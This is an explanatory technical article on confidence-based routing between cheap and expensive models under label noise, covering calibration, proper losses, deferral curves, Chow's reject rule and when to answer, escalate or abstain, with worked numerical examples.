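# Confidence-based model routing under label noise: when to answer, escalate or abstain

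## What is a confidence-based router, and what is label noise?

A confidence-based router is a rule that divides queries between a cheap model, called the weak model, and an expensive one, called the strong model. The strong model is usually a larger system and sometimes a human expert. The weak model answers every query first. If its confidence in its answer is high enough, the router keeps that answer. Otherwise, the router escalates the query to the strong model. The purpose is to save money and time on the queries that the weak model can handle.

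Current prices show how much routing can save. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, lists Astra at $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Sol at $2 and $10, a quarter as much. If both models use the same number of tokens, Sol answers every query first, and 30% of queries then go to Astra, the total cost is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 of what Astra alone would cost, and the saving falls to zero if 75% of queries go to Astra.

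*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests a router with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the weak model and GPT-OSS-20B as the strong one. The router escalated when the weak model's predicted chance of success fell below a threshold. It matched the strong model's accuracy of 91.2% at 17% lower cost and did far better than escalating at random.

### Cascades, routers and the threshold

These systems differ in when they make the decision. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing, which uses the query to pick a model before any model has answered, from cascading, in which the weak model answers first and the query moves on only if that answer looks poor. Routing in this narrow sense avoids paying for a discarded first attempt. At the prices above, 30% escalation would cost 0.475 of the Astra bill instead of 0.55. However, *RLCascadeRouter*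 (2026) points out that routing cannot revise its choice once the answer is there. The two designs also need different estimates, which *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) calls ex-ante quality estimation, which predicts how well a model will do on a query, and post-hoc quality estimation, which judges an answer already written.

These terms are used loosely, though. The system in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* is called a cascade, but its estimate comes from the weak model's internal activations before the model generates anything. "Router" can cover both designs, and label noise affects both in the same way.

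Write p(y | x) for the probability that the weak model gives to answer y on query x. The threshold rule has a single parameter, c:

escalate x if max_y p(y | x) < c; otherwise keep the weak model's answer.

Raising c sends more queries to the strong model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the rule is appealing because it doesn't require retraining either model and often performs as well as more elaborate schemes. Dekoninck and colleagues found that every earlier cascade they knew of used some version of it. However, the formula has no term for how well the strong model would do on x.

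### Ways of scoring confidence

The maximum probability is the simplest score. Entropy, −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x), uses the whole distribution and rises as the prediction spreads out. With three possible answers, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum but different entropies. Divided by log 3 to give a scale from 0 to 1, the entropies are 0.63 and 0.95, so a router with a threshold between these values will escalate only the second prediction.

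Free-text answers don't come from a short list that a model can spread probability over. Instead, a language model gives each successive token a probability, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower: five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiate the result, which gives 0.9 for both answers (perplexity, a common score, is the reciprocal of this figure). Different wordings of the same answer, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", still split its probability between them. Semantic entropy is designed to address this by grouping answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

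Another approach is to ask the weak model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and check whether the answers agree. In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew five answers per query and measured how much the answers' wording overlapped. They compared this score with seven others on 14 datasets, using eight small language models with one to eight billion parameters. The best scores were perplexity and trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from the model's internal state whether it will be right. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly. This ranking may not carry over to larger models. The comparison also judged each score only by how well it tracks whether the weak model is right, which is half of what an escalation decision needs.

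### Label noise

Label noise is randomness or disagreement in the correct label that remains even when the input is fully known. The term often means mistaken labels in a training set, but in its wider sense it also covers questions that competent people answer differently.

Small photographs are a good example. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to sort 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories, such as cat, dog, deer, horse and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. According to Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images, and split votes tended to fall on related pairs, cat with dog and deer with horse. An image this small can lack the detail needed to tell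 a deer from a horse, however skilled the annotator is.

The 35.7% figure overstates the ambiguity. If no image were ambiguous and each worker independently misclicked 2% of the time, all 51 annotators would still agree on only about 36% of the images. The clustering of votes on look-alike animals is better evidence than the 35.7% figure that some of the disagreement comes from the images.

Annotators also disagree about text. In natural language inference, they read two passages and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one item from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022), the first passage is "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again." The second is "Sir James thinks it's absurd." Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction.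 Entailment and neutral are both reasonable, because a nod usually signals agreement but the text never states that Sir James agrees.

Some label disagreement is just careless annotation. Jiang and de Marneffe traced disagreements to uncertain sentence meaning, vague guidelines and annotators' habits. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue that ambiguity in the text should be treated separately, because it reflects real differences of interpretation, while the other causes may reflect error. For a router, the cause matters less than whether anything in the query lets a better model predict the label. Until someone rewrites vague guidelines, the strong model has to guess the label just as the weak one does.

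### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty that comes from label noise is aleatoric, which means that a better model of the same input cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what a particular model has learned, so a better model could remove it. If q(y | x) is the true probability of label y given input x, a model with no epistemic uncertainty predicts q exactly, and any spread in q is aleatoric uncertainty.

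The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up, including what counts as the input. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from earlier work, in which two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second is available. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) crops CIFAR-10H images, sometimes to a quarter of their width and height, to raise their aleatoric uncertainty. Sending such a crop to a stronger classifier may gain little, but sending it to a person who has the full photograph could gain a lot, because that person can see what was cropped out.

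### Calibration and proper losses

Confidence scores are useful only if they track how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration by grouping all inputs that receive the same prediction and requiring the average label in each group to equal that prediction. A calibrated model can still be nearly useless, like a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

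Many models fail to reflect the noise in the labels. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight image classifiers and found that a single model's uncertainty tracked human disagreement only weakly to moderately (rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.55). On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models agreed but the annotators did not, though misclicks inflate this figure. A threshold will tend to keep such images with the weak model, which wastes few escalations but gives the user a confident answer to a disputed question.

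To train or grade probability forecasts, one needs a loss that rewards honesty. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. The standard example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no label y, coded as 1 or 0, and a forecast p of the chance of yes, the loss is (p − y)². If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

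q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term of the Brier formula vanishes when p = q, so a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting q. With q = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. The absolute error |p − y| lacks this property. With q = 0.7, its expected value is smallest at p = 1, so minimizing it leads to overconfident forecasts. The second term of the Brier formula, q(1 − q), remains even for a perfect forecaster and is called the irreducible loss. The first term is the reducible loss.

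### Reading a deferral curve

A router's accuracy depends on the threshold c, which the operator can set anywhere. The usual way to judge a router is therefore a deferral curve, which plots the accuracy of the whole system against the share of queries escalated (some authors plot the error instead). Each value of c gives one point on the curve. The curve runs from the weak model's accuracy, when no queries are escalated, to the strong model's accuracy, when all of them are.

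When queries are escalated at random, accuracy rises in a straight line from the weak model's accuracy to the strong model's as the share escalated grows. If the weak model is right on 70% of queries and the strong model on 90%, escalating a random 30% gives 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% = 76%. A useful router is more accurate than random escalation at the same escalation rate. Suppose the strong model is right on every query the weak model gets right, plus another 20% of all queries. An ideal router would reach 90% accuracy by escalating exactly that 20%, and escalating more would leave accuracy unchanged.

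Over any short stretch, the slope of the curve equals the average escalation gain (the strong model's chance of being correct minus the weak model's) among the newly escalated queries. Where the curve is flat, the operator is paying for the strong model with no average improvement in accuracy. A confidence-based router escalates the least confident queries first, so a batch of pure noise at the bottom of the confidence range makes the curve flat at the start, which puts it below the random line.

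Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, such as the area under it. Moslem and Kelleher cite Wu and colleagues' argument that a high score can reflect the strength of the large model rather than the quality of the routing. Comparing curves for the same pair of models avoids most of this problem.

### Chow's reject rule

The third option is to abstain, which means that neither model answers and the system either accepts a fixed penalty or does something else, such as asking the user what they meant. The theory goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied machines that read printed characters and could reject illegible ones. In 1970, Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections.

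Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention β. Giving the most probable label costs 1 − max_y q(y | x) on average. Abstaining is therefore better exactly when

max_y q(y | x) < 1 − β.

With β = 0.2, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. With two possible labels and β at 0.5 or more, it should never abstain, since guessing does at least as well as abstaining.

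Chow's rule is the same threshold rule, with 1 − β in place of c and true probabilities in place of estimated ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that Chow's problem is the special case of the two-model problem in which the second model is always right. In that case, the escalation gain is the weak model's chance of being wrong, so low confidence is the right signal for escalating. Chow's rule also doesn't depend on the source of the doubt, because the penalty for abstaining is β either way. Escalation, however, helps only as much as the strong model improves on the weak one, and the strong model can also be wrong on a noisy query.

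### Two meanings of 50%

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) includes a pair of sentences about the US Department of Defense. In the first, the return on some funds depends on how well the department manages them, and in the second, the return is certain to be bad. Of 100 annotators, 52 called this a contradiction. A weak model that had learned the annotators' habits perfectly would answer "contradiction" with 52% confidence. At best, the strong model would give the same answer and agree with a randomly chosen annotator 52% of the time.

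Now suppose the weak model has to pick the longer of two obscure rivers and is again 52% confident, this time because its training data barely mentioned either. This question has a definite answer, and a strong model that has learned the rivers' lengths will get it right almost every time.

Checking calibration does not distinguish the two cases. If the weak model predicts 50% for each of 100 yes-or-no queries, it is calibrated whether they are 100 coin tosses or 50 questions whose answer is certainly yes and 50 whose answer is certainly no. A perfect strong model would get about 50 of the coin tosses right, but all 100 of the questions. With c at 0.6, the router escalates all 100 queries in both cases, at the same cost.

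## Why does escalating a noisy query gain nothing?

A confidence threshold depends only on the weak model, but whether an escalation pays depends on both models.

### The optimal rule

For two fixed models, let w(x) be the probability that the weak model answers query x correctly, and s(x) the same probability for the strong model. These are true probabilities, not the models' own estimates. Let c now be the cost of one escalation, measured in wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs a company 50 cents and a call to the strong model costs 2 cents, c is 0.04. Let t be the confidence threshold.

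Keeping the weak model's answer costs 1 − w(x) on average. Escalating costs 1 − s(x) + c. Escalating is therefore cheaper exactly when

s(x) − w(x) > c.

The left-hand side is the escalation gain. The total cost is the sum of the costs for each query, so a router minimises it by making the lower-cost choice every time. This is Proposition 3.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues, who present it as a simple generalisation of an earlier result. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) studied a classifier that can hand a case to a human expert. Their optimal rule does so when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

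The earlier rule doesn't charge for the expert's time, though Mozannar and Sontag point out that a charge is easy to add. Without one, a coin-flip query is a tie between the model and the expert, and their formula happens to send ties to the expert. Noise makes this escalation useless, but it is wasteful only if escalations are charged for or limited.

Many operators limit escalations, for example to 15% of queries, but have not agreed how much weight to give an error, and the rule barely changes for them. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that for any fixed model and any cap on the share of cases going to humans, the best policy still sends a case to a human when the model's expected loss on that case exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. The cap determines the threshold, which never falls below zero. If escalating the remaining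 queries would not reduce expected loss, the best policy escalates fewer than the cap allows.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, with more than two models, the optimal choice is the one with the lowest sum of error probability and cost. On a query that is pure noise, every model has the same error probability, so the optimal choice is the cheapest model.

### The ceiling that noise sets

As before, q(y | x) is the true probability of label y. A model that answers y is right with probability q(y | x), so no model that sees only x can be right more often than max_y q(y | x). It follows that

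s(x) − w(x) ≤ max_y q(y | x) − w(x).

If the weak model already gives the most probable label, the right-hand side is zero and no strong model can improve on it. If the label is a fair coin flip, every answer is right half the time, so the gain is zero even if the weak model guesses at random.

Escalating can still help when the noise is milder. If the labels split 60/40 and the weak model picks the minority label, a strong model that picks the majority label raises expected accuracy by 20 percentage points, which may well be worth the price. So a router shouldn't rule out escalating ambiguous queries. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, argue that it should look for queries whose ambiguity favours the expert.

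The ceiling holds only if both models see the same input. Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert, like the person with the uncropped photograph, to have information that the classifier lacks.

Escalating a noisy query can still help when the user wants a probability rather than a single answer. Soen and colleagues state that, for any loss, the optimal rule is to escalate when the weak model's expected loss exceeds the strong model's by at least c. Suppose the weak model gives a 90% chance of heads for a fair coin. Under the Brier score, its expected loss is (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.41, while a strong model that gives 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. Escalating reduces the expected loss by 0.16, even though both models would call the toss correctly half the time. If the strong model gives the true label probabilities, this difference is the reducible loss. For forecasts, escalating a noisy query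 therefore gains nothing only if the weak model's probabilities are already right.

### What a wrong decision costs

A router's regret is its average cost minus that of the optimal router. Corollary 3.2 of Jitkrittum and colleagues gives a formula for it, which amounts to

regret = average of |s(x) − w(x) − c| over all queries, counting zero wherever the router makes the optimal choice.

Each wrong decision loses the difference between the gain from escalating and the fee. With a fee of c = 0.05, escalating a query whose label is a coin flip loses 0.05, the wasted fee. Failing to escalate a query on which the strong model is 35 points better loses 0.30. Escalating a single noisy query is therefore a fairly small mistake. Most of the damage comes when noisy queries use up a limited budget and leave better candidates with the weak model.

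### When ranking by confidence is enough

The system's accuracy equals the weak model's accuracy plus the total gain on escalated queries divided by the number of all queries. For any given number of escalations, escalating the queries with the largest gains therefore gives the highest accuracy. If its confidence scores are accurate, a confidence-based router instead escalates the queries with the smallest w(x). If ranking by w(x) agrees with ranking by gain, both methods pick the same queries at every escalation rate.

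That is the content of Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues. Formally, the condition is that for any two queries x and x′,

w(x) ≤ w(x′) if and only if w(x) − s(x) ≤ w(x′) − s(x′).

When this holds, thresholding the weak model's true probability of being correct gives the same deferral curve as the optimal rule. The operator doesn't need to know c or estimate anything about the strong model.

In the simplest case, the strong model has a constant error rate. If it is right 90% of the time on every kind of query, the gain from escalating is 0.9 − w(x), which rises as w(x) falls. Ranking by confidence still works if the strong model gets worse on harder queries, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the weak model's. For example, if the weak model is right on 95%, 60% and 40% of three groups of queries, and the strong model on 97%, 90% and 80%, the gains are 2, 30 and 40 points.

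The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Jitkrittum and colleagues describe it as "if and only if" and prove only that it is sufficient. If the strong model is exactly 10 points better on every query, the condition fails, because w(x) varies while the gain is constant. Yet every way of choosing queries gives the same straight deferral curve, so a confidence threshold is as good as any other.

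The lemma also assumes that the router has the true value of w(x). A real router has only the weak model's estimate, which may be badly calibrated. Better calibration would fix that, but w(x) would still not be the right quantity to rank by when the strong model's accuracy varies from query to query.

### A thousand queries

Label noise breaks the condition because it produces queries on which confidence is low but escalating gains nothing. Here is a constructed example with 1,000 queries, each with two possible answers.

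| Queries | Number | Weak model correct | Strong model correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Hard but learnable | 150 | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Coin-flip labels | 150 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The weak model alone gets 665 + 90 + 75 = 830 right. If it is perfectly calibrated within each group, its confidence is 95%, 60% or 50%. A confidence-based router with a budget of 150 escalations uses them all on the coin-flip queries, so the system stays at 830. Escalating 150 random queries would get about 840 right on average, because some of them would be hard but learnable. Ranking by gain escalates exactly the 150 hard but learnable queries and reaches 882.5.

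| Escalations | By confidence | At random | By gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 830 | 830 |
| 150 | 830 | 840 | 882.5 |
| 300 | 882.5 | 850 | 885.5 |
| 1,000 | 896.5 | 896.5 | 896.5 |

The confidence-based router also reaches 882.5 at 300 escalations, but it makes twice as many calls to the strong model to get there. It does worse than random escalation until about 185 escalations and better from then on. An operator who tested it only at a 30% escalation rate would see it clearly beat random escalation and might not notice that half the calls were wasted.

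With c = 0.05, the optimal router escalates only the learnable queries. By the regret formula, the confidence-based router at 150 escalations has a regret relative to the optimal router equivalent to 52.5 wrong answers per 1,000 queries. Escalating the coin-flip queries accounts for 7.5 of these, and failing to escalate learnable queries accounts for the other 45.

A better strong model wouldn't help at this budget. Even if it answered every easy and learnable query correctly, it would be right on only half the coin flips, and the system would stay at 830. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe the same failure when labels are drawn at random from L classes, so that both models are right with probability 1/L. They observed it in an image dataset to which they had added such noise.

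The example is harsh because it has only two possible answers. A calibrated model's confidence then can't fall below 50%, so coin flips always rank lowest. With ten possible answers, other queries may rank below them. A weak model split evenly between "deer" and "horse" has 50% confidence, but it might have only 20% on an image it barely recognises, so a threshold will escalate the unfamiliar image first. Noise does the most harm when it spreads over all the available labels.

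### A specialist strong model

The ranking can also fail without any label noise, if the strong model is good at only some kinds of query. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, 119 of them types of dog. Their weak model, MobileNet V2, had learned all the classes. They trained the strong model, the larger EfficientNet B0, on every dog image but only a fraction of the other images.

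When that fraction was 100%, the strong model was a generalist, and a router that compared both models' confidence did little better than one that used only the weak model's. At 4% and 2%, the comparison brought significant gains, because the simpler router was escalating photographs of other things, whenever the weak model was uncertain, to a strong model that was good mainly at recognizing dogs.

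Sending a photograph of a teapot to a dog specialist can be worse than escalating a noisy query. A coin-flip query has a gain of zero, so the operator loses only the fee and one of the escalations in the budget. The teapot can have a negative gain, because the weak model might have classified it correctly. Switching to a different strong model could help with the teapot, but no model given the same input can predict a coin flip.

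Comparing the two models' confidence isn't a complete solution. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a model trained only on dogs could be highly confident about images without dogs. The comparison also requires running the strong model on every query, which a router can avoid by learning to predict the gain from escalating in advance.

### Queries that neither model can answer

Some questions have a definite answer that neither model knows. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that escalation helps most at medium difficulty, because the weak model is already right on easy questions and both models fail on the hardest ones. Escalating the hardest questions first therefore prioritizes queries that gain nothing. They found this problem on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where both of their models lacked the relevant knowledge.

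For these two models, the deferral curve would start flat, just as it does with label noise, so a flat start doesn't prove that the labels are noisy. The operator can tell the two cases apart by adding a third model or a document search, which could answer the factual questions but not the coin flips.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived an identity that covers both cases. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a confidence score is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). For a model with accuracy a, define

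D = a(1 − a)(AUROC − 0.5),

where the score is always the weak model's confidence, but the answers are those of the model in question. Averaged over all escalation rates, the router's advantage over random escalation is D for the weak model minus D for the strong model. A score that predicts both models' mistakes may therefore be of little use for routing, however well it predicts the weak model's.

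In the 1,000-query example, the weak model's confidence predicts whether its own answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.81, and whether the strong model's answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.83. On average, the router gets about 12 more correct answers per 1,000 queries than random escalation, while ranking queries by the gain from escalation would get 22 more.

Bouchard also tested the effect with simulated confidence scores for eight language models on five benchmarks, using cascades of up to three models. Every score predicted whether its own model was right with an AUROC of 0.90. Some scores reflected only that, while others also reflected how many of the other seven models got the question wrong. As the weight on this shared difficulty rose to its maximum, the first model's advantage over random escalation shrank on every benchmark and turned negative on three. On MATH, a set of competition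 problems, it fell from 3.9 percentage points to −1.1. The scores are artificial, and shared difficulty includes missing knowledge as well as noise, but the result shows that escalation may not help even when a weak model's score predicts its own mistakes well.

### Where confidence remains a good signal

Confidence can still be a good signal when noise is rare, because noisy queries can't use up much of the escalation budget. Suppose the example had 15 coin flips instead of 150, with the other groups unchanged. The confidence-based router would waste 15 of its 150 escalations on coin flips and use the other 135 on learnable queries, gaining about 47 of the 52.5 correct answers available.

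Noise can also be common and do little harm to the ranking, as long as it affects all queries equally. Suppose that each label in a yes-or-no task has the same chance e, below one half, of being flipped. A model that would match the clean label with probability a now matches the recorded one with probability

e + (1 − 2e)a.

Every gain shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, and the queries keep the same order by both confidence and gain. With e = 0.1, a gain of 35 points becomes 28. Fewer escalations are now worthwhile, but a confidence threshold still picks the right ones if it did so before. Confidence thresholds run into trouble when noise is concentrated in some queries and absent from others.

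Experiments with ordinary data have often supported routing by confidence. *Predicting on the Edge* (Narayan, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of the language model T5 with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger models improved most where the smallest was least certain. On film reviews, the mistakes that the largest model corrected were concentrated among the smallest model's most uncertain answers, while the mistakes that both made occurred at all levels of confidence. In the 1,000-query example, by contrast, most of the shared mistakes are among the least confident answers.

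When models classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, sending only the least certain 15% to the largest model gave higher accuracy than using the largest model for every comment. People often disagree about what counts as toxic, so a confidence-based router can evidently work despite some label noise in the dataset.

Bouchard found something similar with real confidence scores from newer models. Across five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring, cascades of at most two models beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. The benchmarks covered mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where most questions have a definite answer, so the results are weak evidence about tasks on which competent people disagree.

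## When is it best to answer, escalate or abstain?

Whether a router should answer a query with the weak model, escalate it or abstain depends on how much of the weak model's expected loss comes from label noise and how much from gaps in what the model has learned.

### The cost of each action

Peale and colleagues assume that the strong model's forecast equals the true label probabilities, q, for every query. The weak model's forecast, p, may differ from q. As with the Brier score, the weak model's expected loss under any proper loss is the sum of two nonnegative parts, the irreducible loss (IL) and the reducible loss (RL).

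The three actions then cost:

- answer: IL + RL
- escalate: IL + α
- abstain: β

Here α is the fee for one escalation, written c in the escalation rule s(x) − w(x) > c, and β is the penalty in Chow's rule. The weak model runs on every query, so its price adds the same amount to each action and does not affect the comparison.

All these quantities must be in the same unit. If a wrong answer again costs 50 cents, a 5-cent call to the strong model gives α = 0.10, and an unanswered query that takes 17.5 cents of staff time gives β = 0.35.

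### The decision tree

Proposition B.1 of Peale and colleagues finds the cheapest action in two steps. The first compares answering with escalating. Both costs contain IL, so it cancels, and escalating is cheaper exactly when RL > α. The second step compares the winner with abstaining:

1. If RL > α, escalate when IL + α < β, that is, when IL < β − α. Otherwise abstain.
2. If RL ≤ α, answer when IL + RL < β. Otherwise abstain.

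In a tie, either action will do.

The choice between answering and escalating depends only on RL, and the choice between escalating and abstaining depends only on IL. The choice between answering and abstaining depends on their sum. If the loss counts errors, the weak model's chance of being wrong is IL + RL, so the router can get this sum from a calibrated confidence score. The sum is enough to choose between answering and abstaining, as Chow's rule does, but not to make the other two choices.

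Escalating is never better than abstaining when β is at most α. Even if the label has no noise, escalating incurs a loss of α, and abstaining incurs no more. An operator whose users barely mind an unanswered question therefore has no use for an expensive strong model, however accurate it is.

### Five groups of queries

The table below applies the rule with α = 0.10 and β = 0.35. Each row gives the averages for a large group of similar queries, and the loss counts wrong answers.

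| Group | IL | RL | Cost of answering | Cost of escalating | Cost of abstaining | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.35 | Answer |
| Learnable | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | Escalate |
| Noisy | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Abstain |
| Mildly noisy | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Answer |
| Noisy and learnable | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Abstain |

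On the mildly noisy queries, the weak model is right only 68% of the time, so a router with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would escalate them. But the strong model would be right only 70% of the time, and this gain of 2 percentage points is smaller than the escalation fee, which is equivalent to 10 points. Abstaining is also slightly worse than answering, so the best action is to give the weak model's doubtful answer.

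Abstaining is best for queries that are both noisy and learnable. Escalating beats answering because RL is twice the fee, but the strong model would still be wrong 30% of the time, and the expected loss from those errors plus the fee is more than the penalty for abstaining.

If β is raised to 1, an unanswered query is as bad as a wrong answer, and abstaining is never the best choice. Instead of abstaining, the router now answers the noisy queries, at a loss of 0.47, and escalates the noisy and learnable ones, at a loss of 0.40. Each switch happens when β passes the loss of the new action. The actions for the other three groups stay the same.

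A confidence threshold can't reproduce these decisions. If the weak model is calibrated, its confidence is 55% on the learnable queries and 53% on the noisy ones, so any threshold that escalates the learnable queries also escalates the noisy ones. Escalating a noisy query wastes 0.08, which is the fee minus the small improvement in accuracy.

A router can do better with all three options than with two. With β back at 0.35, one query from each group has a total cost of 1.22 if the router makes the best choice each time, compared with 1.39 without abstention and 1.42 without the strong model. An extra option cannot raise the cost if the router knows the losses. Peale and colleagues also measured lower costs with all three actions on real sentence pairs.

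### Two thresholds on one score

A simpler design uses only the weak model's confidence, with two thresholds. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) have each model answer if its confidence is high, escalate if it is low and abstain if it is very low. They choose the thresholds to minimise the error rate plus a weighted sum of running costs and abstentions, much the same objective as Peale and colleagues'.

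They compared this design with one in which only the last model may abstain. Letting earlier models abstain cut the overall loss by an average of 2.2% across six benchmarks, with results ranging from 2% worse to 7.3% better. Abstentions rose by 4.1%, while costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. The saving is possible because small and large models tend to fail on the same queries, so a small model can often predict that a large one would abstain.

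The benefit was greatest where running costs mattered a lot and the penalty for abstaining was low. This is consistent with the decision tree, in which escalation requires IL to be below β − α, and a higher fee or a lower penalty lowers that threshold. On XSum, a summarisation benchmark, the loss fell by 24% when a Llama model with one billion parameters could abstain before calling one with 405 billion.

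For the five groups above, two thresholds happen to give the right action every time: abstain below 54% confidence, escalate up to 60% and answer above that. But if RL for the learnable queries were 0.48 instead of 0.40, the weak model's confidence on them would be 47%, the lowest of any group. The router would then abstain at a cost of 0.35, although escalating would still cost only 0.15. Two thresholds work when the strong model also can't answer the queries on which the weak model is least confident.

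Zellinger and colleagues also let the strong model abstain after the router escalates a query, which isn't among Peale and colleagues' three actions. This has no benefit when IL is known, because the router could have abstained at once and avoided the escalation fee, but it might help when IL is unknown. Suppose half the queries in a group are coin flips, half have a definite answer, and the weak model is right 50% of the time on both. Answering costs 0.50, while escalating and abstaining both cost 0.35. If the router escalates everything and the strong model abstains on the coin flips, the cost is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.275. This requires the strong model to identify which queries are coin flips.

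### Why the loss function matters

The split between IL and RL depends on what the system does with the weak model's forecast. If it only needs a label, the natural loss is plain error counting. To fit this into their framework, Peale and colleagues first convert the forecast into its most probable label and then count an error if that label is wrong. Write ŷ for the label the weak model picks. Then

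IL = 1 − max_y q(y | x) and RL = max_y q(y | x) − q(ŷ | x).

This RL is the most that escalation can gain, and it is zero whenever ŷ is the most probable label. The formula doesn't include the weak model's probabilities, so it doesn't matter how wrong they are. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes this loss as proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the same top label as the true probabilities also minimises it.

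Suppose the labels split 60/40 and the weak model gives the majority label a probability of 95%. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give the split for three common losses, which for this query come to:

| Loss | IL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error counting | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Log loss (−ln of the probability given to the actual label) | 0.67 | 0.56 |

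Escalating can be worth a fee only if the user needs the probability, as with the overconfident forecast of a coin toss. The three rows are in different units, so an operator can't simply reuse an α calculated in units of wrong answers.

The weak model's overconfidence still affects abstention. Its forecast implies a 5% chance of error, but the true chance is 40%. With β at 0.35, the system should abstain, but a router that relies on the forecast will answer.

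Under error counting, RL for a single query is either zero or the gap between the best label's probability and the chosen label's. An average RL of 0.02, as in the noisy group, therefore comes from a minority of queries on which the weak model picks a label other than the best one. Ideally, the router would escalate only those queries, but to do so it must be able to distinguish them from the rest.

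Deciding when to escalate is harder when some errors are worse than others. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting an expert equals the expected loss from sticking with the original action after hearing the expert's opinion. An opinion that changes the probabilities but not the best action therefore has no value.

For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. A better model would give a quarter of such patients a 60% chance and the rest a 20% chance. If both kinds of error are equally bad, doctors should treat when the chance is above one half. The better model then changes the decision for a quarter of the patients and improves accuracy by 20 percentage points for them, or 5 points averaged over all the patients. If missing the disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient,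 the threshold drops to one sixth. Every patient is above that threshold under either model, so the better model wouldn't improve any treatment decisions.

Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with an image classifier as the model and five radiologists as the experts. For each radiologist and each of five conditions, they looked at the 10% of images on which the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most. They estimated that the radiologist's opinion left the best action unchanged in 11% of these cases with a threshold of one half, 28% with a threshold of one sixth and 97% with a threshold of five sixths. Few of the classifier's forecasts were near five sixths.

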